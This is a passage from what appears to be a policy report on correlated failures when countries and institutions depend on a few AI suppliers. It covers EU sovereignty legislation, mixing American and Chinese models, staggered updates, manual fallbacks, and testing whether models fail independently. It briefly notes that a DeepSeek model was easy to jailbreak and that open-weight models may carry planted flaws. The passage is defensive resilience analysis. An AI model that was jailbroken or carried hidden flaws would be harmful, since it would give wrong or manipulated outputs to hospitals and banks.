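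*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends that middle powers form partnerships built on complementary strengths instead of seeking an independence that none of them can achieve. This makes economic sense, but it can raise the risk of failure. If one partner provides the chips, another the data centres and another the model, everyone needs all three, as in the arrangement that failed 5.9% of the time. To reduce that risk, the partners would need a substitute for each part, which would use up some of the savings from specialising.

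Chatham House suggests that middle powers explore partnerships with companies such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller models, and research into distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour. A distilled model on a country's own machines would be a good fallback if the large one became unavailable. But it learns the large model's mistakes along with its skills, so it would offer poor protection against wrong answers.

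### The European package

The European Commission's technology package of 3 June 2026 is the largest of these efforts. American companies control more than 70% of the EU's cloud market, according to *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026). The package's Cloud and AI Development Act would sort the cloud services that public authorities use into four tiers, based partly on who owns them, where they are and what foreign parts they depend on. Every public body would have to use services that meet at least the lowest tier.

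The strictest tier would effectively exclude companies under foreign jurisdiction. The Commission expects only about 1% of public services to need it. Jahangir gives national security, defence, law enforcement and border management as examples of work that would need a higher tier. The examples do not include hospitals, which von der Leyen mentioned when she presented the package.

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the law to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public activities would fall into the lowest tier and escape the fuller risk assessment. The next tier would still allow American companies' "sovereign clouds", and the assessment covers software but not hardware. They recommend making several vendors the default for public bodies. This would do more to reduce correlated failure than a rule about ownership, since a European cloud can run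 the same American model as everyone else.

A less prominent part of the package, a "EuroCloud Federation", may help more. It would let EU countries share unused cloud and data centre capacity across borders. Some customers could then use that capacity when their own provider fails, but this would help least when many countries need it on the same day.

The sums include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud and AI, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes them mostly as targets for mobilising investment, so much of the money would have to come from private investors. The act was still a proposal on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

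### Chinese and American suppliers together

A country with one American and one Chinese supplier could have switched to the Chinese one on the night of the June order, whichever American companies the US government had named. A country with two American suppliers could not have counted on switching, because one order could have named both. If the American and Chinese governments each had an independent 5% chance per year of cutting a country off, a country with one supplier from each would lose both in one year out of 400.

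If a country uses one American and one Chinese AI supplier, their failures are probably not independent. A conflict over Taiwan could lead both governments to restrict exports in the same week, and it could also disrupt the factories that make almost all leading chips. Long before that, the US government might make dropping the Chinese supplier a condition of access to American models, leaving the country with only one of the two suppliers it had paid for.

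Where a model is hosted matters as much as its supplier's nationality. A Chinese open-weight model on a Portuguese hospital's own machines would keep running even if the Chinese government objected, and would send no patient data to China. The hospital would still have to check it for planted flaws and add its own safeguards, because the DeepSeek model that FAR.AI tested was easy to jailbreak. A Chinese model that learned from American models' answers may also repeat those models' mistakes.

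### Updates that arrive at different times

Countries that use the same model can still make their failures less simultaneous by staying on a fixed version and updating in turn. Suppose a faulty update goes to five of the twenty countries each week, and each week there is a 50% chance that somebody notices the fault and stops the rollout. The update then reaches about nine countries on average. If the chance is only 10%, it reaches about 17, so staggering the updates achieves very little.

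Staggering updates makes faults easier to notice, however, if the countries compare results. When hospitals in Portugal have the new version and hospitals in Chile still have the old one, a rise in missing allergies only in Portugal suggests the update is the cause. If every country updates on the same day, they can only compare against their own earlier results.

With staggered updates, the last group waits three weeks for repairs, including those that block a dangerous jailbreak. Suppliers could release urgent fixes faster, but even these should go to a small group first, if only for an hour, because CrowdStrike's faulty file went out through a fast channel that sent it to everyone at once. Countries would also have to agree on who goes first, since nobody wants to be the test group every time, and suppliers would have to keep old versions running for longer.

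### Working without the model

A nurse who reads a patient's chart doesn't depend on any AI supplier, cloud provider or foreign government. Manual procedures therefore protect against more kinds of failure, including mistakes that all models share, than any of the technical remedies. People also misread charts, but they don't always misread the same ones as the models.

Practice takes little time compared with what the model saves. If summaries save a ward two hours each morning, working without them one morning a month loses two of the about sixty hours saved. Keeping enough staff is harder. A hospital that cut staff because the model saved time can't get them back during an outage, but it will at least discover the shortage during practice rather than in an emergency. The bank has seconds to decide on each payment, so its manual procedure can cover only a small share of payments, and it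 needs a simple program with fixed limits for the rest.

### Testing for independence

A government can learn very little from a list of suppliers' names about whether they will fail together. If the Chilean bank has one AI supplier for spotting fraud and wants to know whether another would be a real fallback, it needs to compare their base models, training data, computing sites, and legal jurisdictions. It also needs to check whether the second supplier would have enough capacity if everyone switched at once.

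The bank can ask both firms which base model they use, but it should also test the models, because some are related in ways that suppliers don't disclose. Suppose each model misses 4% of known frauds. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same fraud in 0.16% of cases. If both miss it in 1.6% of cases, the second model misses 40% of the frauds that the first one misses. The bank has to check the models' answers against the known outcomes, because two models that agree may both be wrong.

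Training data are harder to check because suppliers reveal little about them. The most useful questions are where the examples of fraud came from and whether another AI model labelled them. Two firms that bought the same set of labelled payments may share its gaps, even if their models differ in every other way.

The bank needs to know which computing sites the two firms use, as well as which cloud company. An outage at a data centre in Memphis on 3 September stopped Grok and affected other companies that rent computers there, ITPro reported. The analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that customers can't judge how concentrated their risk is when suppliers don't explain the causes of such failures. The bank's contract could require both firms to disclose the sites they use and report any change.

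A government with legal authority over the supplier, the cloud company or the firm that wrote the bank's software could order it to stop the service. Two suppliers are independent in this respect only if no single government could stop both services this way.

Capacity is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a bank that tests its fallback supplier on a normal day will find plenty of it. Three equally large suppliers would each have to keep a third of their machines free to take on the customers of one that failed, and few companies would leave expensive equipment idle without payment. The bank can pay for reserved capacity. A regulator could also have many banks switch suppliers on the same morning, which is the only way to find out whether the reserve exists.

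Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that two models fail together less than once in a million payments, the bank would need to check about three million payments without finding a single joint failure. At 1,000 a day, that would take eight years, and both suppliers would replace their models many times before then. Showing that joint failures are rarer than one in 10,000 would take only a month. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together mostly on unusual inputs, so the bank can learn faster by testing difficult cases, such as new kinds of fraud and payments with missing details.
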